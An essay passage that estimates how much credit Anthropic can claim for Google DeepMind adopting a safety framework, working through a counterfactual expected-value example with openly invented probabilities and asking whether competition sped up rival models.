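None of these ratings can show what rivals would have done without Anthropic. Google DeepMind, for example, published its framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after the RSP. But it was already working on a policy in 2023, when the British government asked developers to describe their safety practices. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which scored the replies, gave Google DeepMind 75% and took off points mainly because its scaling policy was still in preparation.

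By 17 November 2026, the framework had existed for 30 months. How much of that time Anthropic can take credit for depends on what would have happened without its influence.

| Without Anthropic, Google DeepMind would have published | Months that Anthropic can claim |
|---|---|
| Never | 30 |
| Six months later | 6 |
| On the same day | 0 |

Suppose the chances of these outcomes are 10%, 60% and 30%. The expected credit is then 0.1 × 30 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.6 months, or about a fifth of what a simple before-and-after comparison would give. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows how much the credit shrinks if a practice would probably have been adopted soon anyway.

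The timing of the six months Anthropic gained, here May to November 2024, also matters. In August 2025, nine months after the later publication date, Google reported that a model had reached its early warning level for weapons of mass destruction, so it would have had a framework in time either way. Publishing in May gave Google's staff more practice and gave governments another example to study before the Seoul summit, but probably prevented little direct harm.

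Six months can matter much more for a working safeguard. A rival might release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, with a filter ready the same day because the company copied Anthropic. If the filter would otherwise have arrived six months later, Anthropic's example prevented six months of unfiltered access to the model.

Now suppose that competition with Anthropic also made the rival finish that model six months sooner. Without Anthropic, the model and the filter would both have arrived six months later, still on the same day. The public would have had no unprotected period either way, so Anthropic's example would have gained nothing, and society would have had six months less to prepare for any danger that the filter doesn't stop. If Anthropic had sped up the model by only one month, five of the six months of protection would remain. The verdict therefore depends on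 how much competition with Anthropic sped up the rival's model, which Anthropic left out of its assessment.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for that estimate. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, had signed a statement about the risks Anthropic was taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led the campaign. The signatures show that many distinguished people are worried, but not how fast OpenAI or Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. Better evidence would have to come from those companies' internal schedules, which might show whether they brought forward a training run or a release because of Claude.
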